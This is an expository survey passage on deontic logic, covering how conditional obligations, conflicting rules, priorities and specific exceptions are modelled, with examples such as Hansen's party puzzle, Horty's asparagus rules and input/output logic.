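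*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) applies the method to a town of cat lovers. Dogs are forbidden, but a house with a dog must have a fence, and a house without a dog must not have a fence. The network for these rules is consistent and has the same shape as the driver's. The paper also distinguishes two kinds of permission. The town explicitly allows people to have a cat or not, so the two options are equally good. It has no rule about bobcats, so worlds with and without a bobcat are not comparable.

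Conditional preferences can fail to merge into one ranking when variables depend on each other. Suppose Ann ought to come to the party if Ben does and stay away if he doesn't, while Ben ought to stay away if Ann comes and come if she doesn't. If both come, it would be better for Ben to stay away. It would then be better for Ann to stay away too, then for Ben to come, and then for Ann to come. Both are now coming again, so the rules imply that both coming is better than itself, and no ranking can satisfy them. Mutual dependence doesn't always produce such a cycle. If Ann and Ben should each do what the other does, no outcome is better than both coming, and none is better than both staying away.

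Without mutual dependence, the best outcome is easy to find by working along the arrows and choosing the better value each time. Comparing two outcomes can be much harder. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) notes that this problem is NP-hard even for networks without cycles, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for all of them.

"All else being equal" leaves no room for unstated exceptions. As we saw, no ranking satisfies both the alcohol rule and the emergency rule if each covers every case in which it applies. The host would have to replace them with a table that settles the conflict in advance, with a separate row for drinking in an emergency. Your preferences about the pub on Sundays are inconsistent for the same reason. Boutilier made this objection to a similar account of goals, arguing that very few goals are worth pursuing whatever else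 is true and that even "Thou shalt not kill" usually has exceptions, such as self-defence.

*Modelling Ceteris Paribus Preferences with Deontic Logic* (Loreggia, Lorini and Sartor, 2022) develops a full logic from this reading. Unlike the networks, the logic assumes that all worlds are comparable. OA is true if A is possible and, whenever two worlds differ on A but agree on every sentence letter that doesn't occur in A, the one where A is true is better.

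Inheritance fails in this logic, which solves the problem of Ross's letter. Suppose it is best to post the letter without burning it, next best to do neither, then to do both, and worst to burn it without posting it. Whether or not you burn the letter, posting it is better than not posting it, so you ought to post it. But doing both is worse than doing neither, so it is false that you ought to post it or burn it. Aggregation also fails in general, but it holds for simple duties that share no sentence letters, such as staying sober and locking the door.

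However, whether something is obligatory can now depend on how we phrase it. "Q" and "Q and (P implies Q)" are logically equivalent, but only the second mentions P. We therefore hold P fixed for the first but not for the second, so one can be obligatory when the other isn't. Loreggia and colleagues offer a variant that holds fixed every letter that doesn't affect whether A is true, which makes equivalent sentences interchangeable again.

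The gentle murderer is a harder case. He cannot kill gently without killing, so a world where he kills gently has no counterpart that differs only in whether he kills. In the model Loreggia and colleagues give, the duty not to kill holds even though killing gently is exactly as good as not killing. This seems a clear failure, because the prohibition was supposed to cover gentle killing too.

### Listing standards in order of priority

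van Benthem and colleagues derive the ranking from an ordered list of standards. For the gentle murderer, the first standard is that he doesn't kill, and the second is that he doesn't kill or kills gently. One world is at least as good as another if it meets every standard that the other meets. This is the compliance ranking again, except that each standard on the list implies the next, so all worlds are comparable. Not killing is best, killing gently comes second and any other killing is worst.

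In *Normal Forms for Priority Graphs*, van Benthem and Grossi (2011) show in general terms that a list can also express priorities between unrelated standards. Suppose that staying sober matters more than driving friends home. We can express this with three standards, each implying the next: "sober and drives", "sober", and "sober or drives". A world where someone stays sober but doesn't drive meets the last two, while one where she drives drunk meets only the last.

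Van Benthem and colleagues also use such lists to study changes in the law. If a code only forbids killing, adding "if you kill, do it gently" at the end splits the lowest level in two. They also treat a permission to kill in self-defence as a new fallback rule. But on this account someone who kills in self-defence still breaks the original rule, just less seriously, whereas a legal exception normally means they have broken no rule.

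Such a list can't represent a dilemma, since it makes all worlds comparable. Priority graphs remove this restriction by leaving some standards unordered. Suppose one code requires murderers to kill gently and another requires them to kill quickly, and nobody can do both. If we place the two lists side by side, one world is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good under both codes. Gentle and quick killings are then not comparable, but either is better than a killing that is neither. On the usual reading of "best" as "unbeaten", a murderer ought to kill gently or quickly but has no duty to choose one in particular, much like the candidate for mayor. Van Benthem and colleagues leave open how to turn such a graph back into a single list. *Priority Structures in Deontic Logic* (2014) applies the approach to other topics in deontic logic.

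### Ranking actions instead of worlds

In *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics*, Sven Ove Hansson (2002) proposes comparing actions directly. If you ought to do A, and failing to do B is at least as bad as failing to do A, then you ought to do B. For instance, if you ought to work hard, and being drunk is worse than not working hard, you ought not to be drunk. Equivalently, anything at least as good as a permitted act is also permitted. Hansson compares omissions because an act can be better than an obligatory one without being obligatory. You ought to return a borrowed car on time, and it would be better to return it washed and with a full tank, but you have no duty to do that.

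This principle doesn't imply inheritance, which Hansson rejects. If you have to take someone's boat without permission to rescue a drowning person, you have a duty to take the boat and rescue them, but not a separate duty to take the boat. Hansson proved that, if all actions are comparable and the comparison is transitive, inheritance is guaranteed only when a less specific act is always at least as good as a more specific one. That condition is hard to believe, since taking the boat and rescuing someone is better than just taking the boat.

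Preferences between actions are presumably still related to worlds. Hansson considers judging an action by the best and worst outcomes that include it. Counting only the best outcome brings back the principles of SDL, including inheritance, while counting only the worst makes even contradictions obligatory. Combining the two works better, but the resulting logics are complicated, and Hansson concluded that nobody had yet found a semantics that was as simple as SDL's and avoided SDL's implausible results. *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) uses a different comparison. For each option, the agent imagines a situation that differs as little as possible from the actual one, then prefers the option whose situation has the higher utility.

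Hansson's proposal covers a single situation and isn't meant to represent general rules, so it can't merge the host's two instructions. But it can describe the conflict they lead to, even if all the guest's options are comparable. An act is permitted if it is good enough and forbidden otherwise. If driving drunk and leaving her friend on the floor both fall below that standard, both are forbidden, even if one is clearly worse. She then ought to drive and ought not to drive. She has no duty to burn the curtains, as long as leaving them alone is good enough.

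## How do you choose between rules that cannot all be obeyed?

We can derive a person's duties from a list of rules by ranking worlds, or we can work directly from the list. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) recommend the second approach in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*. They point out that SDL represents only the obligations and permissions that hold in a situation, not the norms that produce them, and they want the semantics to centre on norms rather than on ideality or preference.

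Like von Wright, Hansen distinguishes rules from reports about them. The order "if you drink anything, don't drive" is neither true nor false, but the report that its recipient must not drive is either true or false.

A rule has an antecedent and a consequent, and Hansen sorts rules by what the known facts imply about the two:

- A rule is triggered if the facts imply its antecedent.
- It is satisfied if they imply both its antecedent and its consequent.
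- It is violated if they imply its antecedent and the negation of its consequent.

A guest who has had three glasses of wine and hasn't yet decided how to get home has triggered the alcohol rule, but has neither satisfied nor violated it. A sober guest hasn't triggered it, so she doesn't satisfy it either. Gillies, by contrast, counted a preference as satisfied whenever its antecedent was false. A later puzzle depends on this difference.

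Rules conflict when the facts trigger them and make it impossible for all their consequents to be true.

### As many rules as possible

The simplest rules are plain commands, which have no antecedent. Suppose A is obligatory if the commands on the list together imply A. This gives exactly standard deontic logic (SDL) as long as the commands are consistent. If they conflict, they imply everything, so everything is obligatory.

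The usual solution is to keep only as many commands as someone can obey together. A maximal consistent subset of the list is a consistent set of its commands that would become inconsistent if we added any other command from the list. Suppose the guest's list is "drive", "don't drive" and "thank your host". It has two such subsets, one with "drive" and "thank your host" and the other with "don't drive" and "thank your host".

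We can now define obligation in two ways. On the cautious definition, A is obligatory if every maximal consistent subset implies it. The guest ought to thank her host and has no duty either way about driving. If Ada's list is "go to the circus" and "go to the meeting", she ought to do one or the other. On the permissive definition, A is obligatory if at least one maximal consistent subset implies it. The guest ought to drive and also ought not to drive, and Ada ought to go to each event. Nobody has to burn the curtains on either definition, because no consistent subset implies that. Only the cautious definition keeps aggregation.

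Smith's case is easy on both accounts. "Fight or serve" and "don't fight" are consistent, so they form a single subset, which implies that he ought to do alternative service.

The list also separates two arguments that a logic of "ought" sentences had to treat alike. Roberts was supposed to register for national service despite a conflict about his taxes, while the traveller with conflicting duties about taking the train to London was not supposed to buy a ticket. Suppose the law gives Roberts two commands, "pay" and "register", and his other commands are "don't pay" and "volunteer". Both maximal subsets contain "register" and "volunteer", so he ought to do both even on the cautious definition. The traveller has a single command, "take the train and buy a ticket for it", which conflicts with "don't take the train". One of the subsets does not imply buying a ticket, so he has no duty to buy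 one on the cautious definition. This supports van Fraassen's suspicion that we need to look at the commands behind the "ought" sentences. However, the wording of a code now matters. If the law had combined Roberts's two commands into one, "pay and register", he would have no duty to register on the cautious definition, although both versions of the law require the same acts.

The definitions don't always give the right result when commands conflict. Laura, the historian, has a command to report each claim correctly and an instruction from the therapist to include a mistake. One maximal subset contains all the commands about the claims and leaves out the therapist's instruction. Each of the others contains the instruction and leaves out the command about one claim. So on the cautious definition, she ought to make at most one mistake, but needn't make any. The therapist's instruction was supposed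 to take precedence, but the list of commands doesn't show that.

To find out what is obligatory in circumstances C, we consider only commands that someone can carry out together when C is true, and we use C in working out what they imply. In Hansen's example, I have to send you a card or phone you, so if I can't send a card, I ought to phone. Hansen's axioms for the cautious version include aggregation, reasoning by cases, cautious monotony and a ban on conflicts for possible antecedents, all of which also hold for smooth rankings. They agree because the unbeaten C-worlds on the compliance ranking are those that comply with a maximal set of commands, so both methods give the same duties. Working from the list can therefore change the duties only when the commands themselves have antecedents.

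### Input/output logic

Van Fraassen wrote of the relations between conditional commands that he could "only profess ignorance of them". The best-known theory of them is now input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000. The facts are the input and the obligations are the output. The basic operation has three steps:

1. Work out everything that the facts imply.
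2. Collect the consequents of all the rules whose antecedents are among these implications.
3. Work out everything that the collected consequents imply.

Makinson and van der Torre call this simple-minded output, and it already avoids several problems. Facts don't automatically become obligations, so a robber has no duty to rob. Contraposition fails, because having your best suit in the laundry triggers neither the order to wear it in dry weather nor the order to wear a raincoat in the rain. The strange result about ties also disappears, because a Friday triggers the rule that requires a tie, but nothing follows about which date it ought to be. Inheritance still holds because of the third step, so Ross's letter remains a problem.

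We can add three further kinds of reasoning. The first uses the facts again in the third step. Suppose a rule says that if you have a cold, you must stay in bed or wear a scarf. If you have a cold and are not staying in bed, you ought to wear a scarf. We reach this conclusion by combining the rule's consequent with the fact that you are not staying in bed. But then the facts also count as output, so the theory implies that a person who has hit someone ought to have hit them. Hansen thinks this is less worrying than it was for rankings, because anyone can check that no rule on the list demands hitting people.

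Reasoning by cases is useful when the facts are incomplete. Suppose there is one rule that guests who have had wine should take a taxi, and another that guests who have had beer should do so. The host knows that a guest had one or the other but not which. "Wine or beer" implies neither antecedent, so the basic operation triggers neither rule. To reason by cases, we consider every complete way of filling in the facts and keep only the conclusions that follow in all of them, including that the guest should take a taxi. Hansen notes that this is controversial in law. If a defendant certainly committed one of two crimes but nobody can tell which, some lawyers would convict under the milder law, while the defence would object.

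The remaining addition is reusable output, which lets an obligation trigger further rules. This is deontic detachment again. In one of Hansen's examples, your job requires you to develop new methods. If you develop them, you owe it to yourself to apply for a bonus, and if you don't develop them, you must not apply. With reusable output, you ought to apply for the bonus, which is odd because you may never develop anything. Defenders reply that you ought to develop new methods and apply, and that mentioning only the second half sounds wrong, like telling a parachutist only that they ought to jump. Makinson accepts reusable output and Sven Ove Hansson rejects it. It seems most doubtful when the two rules concern different people. Pigozzi and van der Torre's list of open challenges includes deriving obligations for people who can't assume that others will do their duty.

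None of this handles conflicts, because the basic operation allows unrestricted strengthening of the antecedent. If the guest's drinking triggers the alcohol rule, learning about an emergency doesn't change that. When her friend collapses, the operation yields both "drive" and "don't drive", and therefore everything. Makinson and van der Torre added a constraint in 2001. Instead of the whole list, we use the maximal subsets of rules whose output is consistent, and then choose between the cautious and the permissive definition as before. Without an emergency, the cautious version concludes that the guest ought not to drive after drinking. It withdraws this conclusion when there is an emergency, which makes it nonmonotonic.

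In contrary-to-duty cases, the output must also be consistent with the facts. The designated driver's rules are "don't drink", "if you don't drink, drive" and "if you drink, don't drive". When she has been drinking, no acceptable subset can include "don't drink". The other two rules remain, and only the rule against driving is triggered, so she ought not to drive. "Don't drink" is no longer in the output, but it stays on the list of rules and counts as violated. This is an advantage over Prakken and Sergot's restriction to worlds that are still possible, because we can give the driver the right advice and still record what she did wrong.

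The cautious version also gives the right result for Gillies's runner, because the rule about sunglasses belongs to every maximal subset on a January run. It still doesn't resolve the conflict between the general preference for going to the pub and the preference against going on Sundays, since neither overrides the other.

### How the material conditional returns

As we saw, adding both reasoning by cases and use of the facts, without restricting either, turns rules back into material conditionals.

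Suppose that if you have a cold, you must stay in or wear a scarf, and if it is freezing, you must wear a scarf. All we know is that either you have a cold and are going out, or it is freezing. You should obviously wear a scarf. To show this for the first case, we have to use the fact that you are going out, which we are given only in that case. So in each case, we need to combine the consequents of the triggered rules with all the facts of that case, including those we didn't know at the start.

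Hansen proves that B is then obligatory given C exactly when B follows from C together with the material conditionals corresponding to the rules.

Suppose first that B follows from C and the material conditionals. Take any complete case in which C is true, and any rule "if P, do Q". P is either true or false in that case.

1. If P is true, the rule is triggered. Q is then among the collected consequents, and Q implies the material conditional "P implies Q".
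2. If P is false, not-P is one of the facts of the case, and it also implies "P implies Q".
3. So every material conditional follows in every case, and therefore B does too.

For the other half, suppose that B does not follow from C and the material conditionals.

1. There is then a complete case in which C and all the material conditionals are true and B is false.
2. If a rule is triggered in this case, its consequent is already true there, because its material conditional is true.
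3. The collected consequents therefore add nothing to the facts of the case. Since B is false in it, B does not follow.
4. So B does not come out in every case, and it is not obligatory.

The proof does not depend on Hansen's notation. A rule with a false antecedent was supposed to have no effect, but making full use of the facts gives it one, because the antecedent's falsity is a fact that implies the material conditional.

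Weaker combinations still have part of this problem. If we reason by cases but add only what we knew at the start, contraposition fails in general, but someone whose suit is in the laundry still has to wear a raincoat. Combining reasoning by cases with reusable output has the same effect. In the rainy case, the raincoat rule is triggered. In the dry case, the suit rule is triggered, which contradicts the fact that you aren't wearing the suit. A contradiction implies everything, including that it is raining, so the raincoat rule is triggered here too. Hansen concludes that we apparently have to choose between reasoning by cases and using the circumstances. Using the circumstances seems harder to give up, since people who apply rules usually know which case they are in.

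### Mother, friend and acquaintance

A stalemate is often the wrong result, because people know which rules matter more. With plain commands, priorities are easy to add. We go through the list from the most important command to the least, and keep each one that is consistent with those already kept. If two commands are equally important, we try both orders. If Laura's therapist comes first and her claims are equally important, she ought to make exactly one mistake.

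Hansen shows how badly this can go with conditional rules. You have an invitation to a party, and three people tell you what to do:

- Your mother says that if you drink anything, you shouldn't drive.
- Your best friend says that if you go to the party, you should do the driving.
- An acquaintance says that if you go to the party, you should have a drink with them.

Your mother is the most important person in your life, so her rule comes first. Your friend's rule comes second, because your friend drove last time and it is your turn. Your friend wouldn't mind if you had one drink, and the acquaintance doesn't care whether you are driving. You go to the party.

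Hansen thinks it is clear what you must do, which is drive and turn down the drink. This obeys your mother and your friend and disappoints only the acquaintance. But suppose you always apply the highest-ranked triggered rule that is consistent with what you have already accepted:

1. Going to the party triggers your friend's rule and the acquaintance's. Your friend ranks higher, so you ought to drive.
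2. Your mother's rule is not triggered yet, so the acquaintance's is next. Drinking is consistent with driving, so you ought to drink.
3. Drinking triggers your mother's rule. It requires you not to drive, but you have already accepted that you ought to drive, so you can't apply it.

You end up drinking and driving, the one combination that the most important person ruled out. Considering only the rules that the party itself triggers doesn't help, because the procedure then stops after the second step.

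You could reconsider and let your mother's rule replace your best friend's once it is triggered, since hers ranks higher. You then drink and leave the car behind. This respects your mother, but it lets down your best friend to please an acquaintance, whose rule ranks lower.

The puzzle predates the party example. Jussi Rintanen, who credits Gerhard Brewka with inventing it, used a version about belief. In Hansen's telling, you remember from physics that lightning can't strike people in cars, a coroner reports that lightning struck a man, and a neighbour says the man must have been drinking and driving. You trust physics most and the neighbour least, so you should conclude that the neighbour is wrong rather than the coroner.

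These procedures all fail because they apply any triggered rule that is consistent with the rules they have already accepted. In the answer Hansen wants, you drive and don't drink, so you don't apply the acquaintance's rule even though it is triggered and consistent with driving. None of these procedures can give that answer, however they use the ranking.

### Choosing the rules before applying them

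Hansen solves this by selecting rules before checking which are triggered. A set of rules is obeyable if the facts leave some way of acting that violates none of them. We go through the rules in order of importance, keep each one that is obeyable together with those already kept, and then apply those of the kept rules that are triggered.

At the party, we keep your mother's rule, and we also keep your friend's, since you can obey both by driving sober. We drop the acquaintance's rule because obeying it along with your friend's would mean drinking and driving, which your mother's rule forbids. Of the two rules we kept, only your friend's is triggered, so you ought to drive but have no duty to drink.

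The method also works after a lapse. If you have already had a drink, you can no longer obey both your mother and your friend. We keep your mother's rule and drop your friend's, so you ought not to drive.

One remaining difficulty is that the method rejects the acquaintance's request without implying that you should turn down the drink, which is less than Hansen's own description of the right answer. You have no duty to stay sober because none of the three rules has "don't drink" as its consequent. We could derive that duty from your duty to drive and your mother's rule against driving after a drink, but this would be contraposition, which we wanted to avoid.

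The other difficulty is that obeyability is defined with material conditionals, so they still influence which rules we keep. Take the orders about the suit and the raincoat, and add a less important order not to wear a raincoat when you visit your sister. You are visiting her, your suit is in the laundry, and we don't know whether it is raining. The only way to avoid violating the first two orders is for it to rain and for you to wear a raincoat. The third order is therefore not obeyable together with them, so we drop it. In doing so, we treat the fact that your suit is in the laundry as if it were evidence of rain. This is a milder problem than a duty to wear a raincoat, and it disappears once we know that it is dry, but we shouldn't drop a rule for such a reason.

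### Rules as reasons

John Horty, whose version of Smith's case we have been using, instead treats rules as defaults, which are steps people may take unless something stands in the way (*Defaults with Priorities*, 2007, and the book *Reasons as Defaults*, 2012). A triggered default is a reason, and it is defeated if a higher-ranked triggered default supports an incompatible conclusion.

Horty looks for a set of defaults that supports itself. Given the facts and the conclusions of the set, its members must be exactly the triggered defaults that are neither defeated nor inconsistent with those conclusions. There are three candidates at the party:

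- **Friend and acquaintance:** You drive and drink. Your mother's rule is now triggered and defeats your friend's, so your friend's rule does not belong in the set.
- **Friend alone:** You drive. The acquaintance's rule is triggered, and nothing defeats it or contradicts it, so it should be in the set too.
- **Mother and acquaintance:** You drink and don't drive. Your friend's rule is triggered but defeated, and nothing stands in the way of the other two. This set supports itself.

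Horty's theory therefore implies that you ought to drink and leave the car. If several sets support themselves, we again have to choose whether an obligation must follow from all of them or from at least one.

| Method | Rules kept | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked triggered rule first | friend, acquaintance | drink and drive |
| Horty | mother, acquaintance | drink and don't drive |
| Hansen | mother, friend | drive, with no duty to drink |

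Horty defends this kind of verdict with a case about soldiers. A captain orders a soldier to turn on the heating in winter. A major, who outranks the captain, orders that the window stay closed. A colonel, who outranks both, orders the soldier to open the window whenever the heating is on. The soldier may disobey an order only if obeying orders of equal or higher rank prevents him from following it. According to Horty, he should turn on the heating and open the window. He disobeys the major, but the colonel's order excuses him.

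It is less obvious that the soldier needs to turn on the heating at all. If he leaves it off and keeps the window closed, he disobeys only the captain, who has the lowest rank. If making sure that the colonel's order never applies counts as obeying the colonel, the soldier has an excuse, because the colonel's and the major's orders together prevent him from obeying the captain. But if people can obey only triggered orders, as Hansen's definition of a satisfied rule suggests, the colonel's order is irrelevant while the heating is off, and the soldier has no excuse.

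Horty's answer therefore suits someone who responds to reasons already in force, and Hansen's suits someone who looks ahead. At the party, looking ahead seems right, because you can see before accepting the drink that it will bring your mother's rule into play and stop you from driving your friend home. The soldier's case is harder, because a captain might reasonably expect a soldier to obey when no order currently in force conflicts with the captain's.

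### Two systems from 2025

In *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, Piazza and Sabatini (2025) add a proof method to this approach. Each line of a derivation carries two lists, one of conditions that must hold and one of things that must not follow. A derivation counts as a proof only if every line respects its lists. They show that an obligation has a proof exactly when it belongs to at least one maximal set of conclusions that the rules can jointly produce. They prefer this permissive definition because they think a cautious reasoner would discard too many viable obligations.

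Their system also lets people apply rules to facts they have only assumed. Suppose that adults have jobs unless they are students, that employed people must file a tax form, and that students must pay tuition. If all we know about Mary is that she is an adult, we assume that she has a job and conclude that she ought to file the form. If we learn that she is a student, we withdraw this conclusion and conclude instead that she ought to pay tuition. In their version of Chisholm's case, a manager ought to review a budget and ought not to submit it without a review. If she doesn't review it, we can prove that she ought not to submit it, but we can't prove that she ought both to review it and not to submit it, so the system avoids the pragmatic oddity.

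One of their optional additions seems too strong. It implies that people have a duty to cycle, because they have a duty not to pollute and cyclists don't pollute. By the same reasoning, people also have a duty to walk and a duty to stay at home, although doing any one of these would be enough to avoid polluting.

Piazza and Sabatini leave priorities for later, and the party example shows why they are difficult to add. Without your mother's rule, the other two produce a duty to drive and drink. In this system, a new rule never removes a permissive obligation, so you can trust a proof that uses a few rules without checking the others. But your mother's rule is supposed to remove the duty to drive and drink. Once rules have priorities, a proof also has to establish that no higher-priority rule blocks its conclusion.

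In *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) use answer set programming, in which a programmer describes a problem and software finds the possible worlds that fit the description. They write each obligation as a constraint that excludes worlds. The alcohol rule excludes any world where the guest has been drinking and drives. They acknowledge that narrow scope and wide scope lead to the same constraint, but hold that the two differ in which world the antecedent has to be true in.

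This encoding is simple, but it has much in common with the material conditional. If the program requires each world to have either rain or no rain, and your suit is in the laundry, only worlds with rain and a raincoat are left.

For Chisholm's case, Gupta and colleagues attach an exception to the first duty, so that the program drops the constraint if Jones is known not to go. In the only remaining world, he stays at home and doesn't announce a visit. They compare dropping a violated obligation to what a person would do. But the program still needs to record the violation, which it can do if the programmer names the exception. In a longer example about a borrowed car, the borrower must return it, do so by noon, and leave the battery at its earlier level. The programmer lists a wrecked car, an illness and a lack of money as separate excuses for the three duties.

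If the three rules at the party are written as constraints without exceptions, no possible world satisfies them all. If the programmer exempts drivers from the acquaintance's rule, the program finds the right answer, a world where you drive sober, but the programmer has resolved the conflict by hand. Gupta and colleagues mention that Hatschka and others instead use soft constraints, which a world may break for a penalty. If breaking your mother's rule carries the largest penalty and breaking the acquaintance's carries the smallest, the world with the lowest penalty is again the one where you drive and don't drink, and nobody has to write an exception.

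## When does a more specific rule override a general one?

In Hansen's party example, you knew how important each person's rule was. Most rules come without a ranking, so people often follow the more specific one. If a rule about all meals conflicts with a rule about asparagus, they follow the asparagus rule whenever asparagus is served.

### Fingers, napkins and asparagus

John Horty introduced the standard example in 1993. Let f be "you eat with your fingers", n "you put your napkin on your lap" and s "you are served asparagus". There are three rules of etiquette:

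1. O(not-f). You ought not to eat with your fingers.
2. O(n). You ought to put your napkin on your lap.
3. O(f/s). If you are served asparagus, you ought to eat with your fingers.

If a child knows only the rule against eating with fingers, she should apply it to asparagus and conclude O(not-f/s). Once she learns the asparagus rule, she should withdraw that conclusion, because O(f/s) requires the opposite. But she should still conclude O(n/s), since the asparagus rule doesn't concern napkins.

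Unrestricted strengthening lets her derive O(n/s), but also O(not-f/s), which contradicts the asparagus rule. Without any strengthening she can derive neither, so she no longer knows what to do with her napkin once she learns that asparagus is being served. Parent's *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics* calls the search for a middle course the strengthening problem. The solution must be nonmonotonic for O(not-f/s) to follow from the rule against fingers alone but not from all three rules.

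Some logicians keep an ordinary logic and add an unstated premise, usually a permission. With rational monotony, for example, we can derive O(n/s) from O(n) if it is permitted that you are served asparagus. But this permission is inconsistent with the two rules about fingers, even though it sounds harmless.

### Forbidden asparagus

Horty's objection to the ranking semantics is that O(not-f) and O(f/s) together entail O(not-s), so you ought not to be served asparagus. The proof is short:

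1. Suppose you are served asparagus in some world w that is among the best overall.
2. You don't eat with your fingers in w, by O(not-f).
3. No world is better than w, so w is also among the best worlds with asparagus.
4. You do eat with your fingers in w, by O(f/s). This contradicts line 2.
5. So you are not served asparagus in any of the best worlds, and O(not-s) is true.

Parent calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception. The office with two rules about ties had a similar problem, which an employer could avoid by leaving some worlds uncompared. That doesn't help here, because the proof doesn't assume that the ranking is transitive or compares all worlds.

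The napkin rule also isn't guaranteed to hold for meals with asparagus. Since asparagus is forbidden, rational monotony doesn't apply, and a ranking can satisfy all three rules even if the best meals with asparagus have no napkin.

Parent calls the conclusion, "You ought not to be served asparagus", a category mistake (Gilbert Ryle's term), like the claim that the number two is blue. This seems too strong. The sentence makes sense, and a doctor might say it to a patient with an allergy, but it doesn't follow from two rules about eating with your fingers.

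Researchers on default reasoning had found ways to carry rules over to exceptional cases, for instance from "birds have wings" to "penguins have wings". Parent reports that Horty doubted these methods would work for obligations, because he saw no reason why a plate of cold asparagus should take us into non-ideal worlds. His doubt was reasonable, because the methods usually rank exceptional cases below normal ones. That suits penguins, but a world where asparagus is served is no less ideal than one where beans are served.

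### The rule that disappears

In *A Preference-Based Approach to Defeasible Deontic Inference* (2020), Delgrande ranks worlds by the rules they violate, but ignores a violation if a more specific rule applies and requires the opposite. For example, suppose a first-aid robot has two rules: give water to people who are overheated, but don't give it to those who are overheated and barely conscious, because they might inhale it. If the robot gives no water to an overheated, barely conscious person, it violates the general rule, but this violation doesn't affect the ranking.

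One rule dominates another if its antecedent logically implies the other's, but not the reverse, and their consequents contradict each other. A violation of a rule in a world counts unless the antecedent of some dominating rule is true there. One world is at least as good as another if every violation that counts in it also counts in the other.

Delgrande's main example has pizza in place of asparagus. With asparagus, the two rules about fingers give this result:

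| | You use your fingers | You don't use your fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Asparagus | nothing counts | the asparagus rule counts |
| No asparagus | the rule against fingers counts | nothing counts |

Two of the four worlds tie for best, and you have asparagus in one of them, so O(not-s) is false. The napkin rule still applies when you have asparagus, because nothing dominates it.

Gillies considered this repair for the rule about the pub on Sundays. It gives the expected duty in five of the six cases that Gillies's constructions were tested on. It fails in the case of Alex and Chris because the rule about Chris is more specific only given the fact that Chris never goes out without Alex, which Delgrande's definition ignores because it compares antecedents by logic alone.

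The cost is that O(not-f) is now false. You use your fingers in one of the two best worlds, so the general rule no longer holds as an unconditional obligation, although nobody has repealed it. Parent calls this the drowning effect and objects that it makes compliance hard to check. To find out whether someone has broken an obligation, we normally assume that the obligation holds. (Researchers on defaults use "drowning" for a different problem, the loss of rules like the one about napkins.)

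Delgrande has a partial defence. The rule against eating with fingers is still on the list, so we can check who has broken it, and O(not-f/not-s) is still true. Delgrande also doesn't claim to derive obligations, only the best outcome that the rules and the facts allow. But the problem affects outcomes too. The introduction to Delgrande's paper says that if you are eating out on a Thursday, the best outcome is that you don't eat with your hands. This doesn't follow from the ranking, because eating pizza by hand is among the best outcomes on a Thursday, so the general rule gives no guidance until we know what you are eating.

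### Exceptions and fallback rules

The rule "if you kill, kill gently" also has a more specific antecedent than "do not kill", but it isn't an exception to that prohibition. If it overrode the prohibition, a gentle killing would be no worse than no killing.

Delgrande's ranking has this result if we write the fallback rule as O(k and g/k), where k is "you kill" and g is "you are gentle". The fallback rule then dominates the prohibition, because its consequent contradicts the prohibition's consequent, not-k, and its antecedent is more specific. Delgrande instead writes the consequent as g alone. Being gentle is compatible with not killing, so neither rule dominates the other and the ranking is correct. But it shouldn't matter which formula we choose, since someone who says "kill gently" could mean either.

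Van der Torre and Tan (1995), in *Cancelling and overshadowing*, had argued that a logic must distinguish two ways in which an obligation can give way. Another conditional obligation can cancel it, or a violation can overshadow it. The rule for asparagus cancels the rule against eating with fingers, so someone who eats asparagus by hand has broken no rule. The killing only overshadows the prohibition on killing, which the killer has still broken.

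Parent's test for overriding has three conditions, and the last one makes this distinction. A rule overrides another if:

1. the two consequents can't both be true, given the fixed facts;
2. its antecedent logically implies the other rule's antecedent, but not the reverse;
3. its antecedent is logically compatible with the other rule's consequent.

Condition 3, which Parent takes from another 1995 paper by Tan and van der Torre, asks whether you could still obey the general rule in the special case. You can eat asparagus with a fork, but you can't kill someone without killing. The table applies the test to some of the rules we have met:

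| Possibly overridden rule | Possibly overriding rule | Consequents clash | More specific antecedent | Compatible | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| don't use your fingers | if there is asparagus, use them | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| don't kill | if you kill, kill gently | yes | yes | no | no |
| don't drink | if you drink, don't drive | no | yes | no | no |
| if you drink, don't drive | if there is an emergency, drive | yes | no | yes | no |

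One weakness is that only condition 1 takes the fixed facts into account. Suppose the rules for the holiday cottage forbid fences, with a fallback rule that if there is a picket fence, there must be a white fence. If "there is a picket fence" and "there is a fence" are separate sentence letters, logic alone doesn't connect them, so a picket fence is formally compatible with there being no fence. The fallback rule then passes all three conditions, and white picket fences become legal. The simplest repair is to use the fixed facts in every condition. This would also give the right answer about Alex and Chris, because the rule about Chris would then be the more specific one.

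Condition 3 also rules out Delgrande's treatment of permissions, which translates "if you are eating pizza, you may use your hands" as the obligation "if you are eating pizza with your hands, use your hands". Nobody can break this obligation, but it dominates the general ban. Eating pizza by hand is then exactly as good as eating it with a fork, which is what a permission should achieve. By Parent's test, however, the translated rule overrides nothing, because nobody who is eating pizza by hand can obey the ban. Parent leaves exception-creating permissions for future work.

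### One ranking for what is normal, another for what is good

Parent wants to keep the general rule without forbidding the exception. In Parent's view, someone who says "don't eat with your fingers" assumes that circumstances are normal, and people don't normally eat asparagus. The system therefore has two lists of rules, one for obligations and one for what is normally the case, and each list produces its own ranking.

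Suppose the normality list has two entries: people normally don't have asparagus, and people at the restaurant normally do. The simplest method would treat these entries equally. At the restaurant, having asparagus violates the general entry and not having it violates the specific one, so neither would be more normal than the other. It would then be false that people at the restaurant normally have asparagus, even though that is the second entry.

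Parent instead uses a lexicographic method from Daniel Lehmann (1995), which works like alphabetical order:

1. Sort the entries into levels with the same test that System Z used to group preferences. More specific entries end up on higher levels.
2. To compare two worlds, count the entries each one goes against in the most specific level. The world with fewer is more normal.
3. If they tie, compare them on the next level down, and so on.

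The restaurant rule is on the higher level because people at the restaurant can't follow it without breaking the general rule. The most normal worlds are those where you are not at the restaurant and have no asparagus. All worlds where you have asparagus are next, and worlds where you are at the restaurant without asparagus are last.

This method would not work for obligations. Eating asparagus with your fingers breaks the general rule, so it would rank below eating something else without using your fingers, and the exception would again count as a fault. Parent therefore uses Delgrande's method for ideality, with the new test for overriding.

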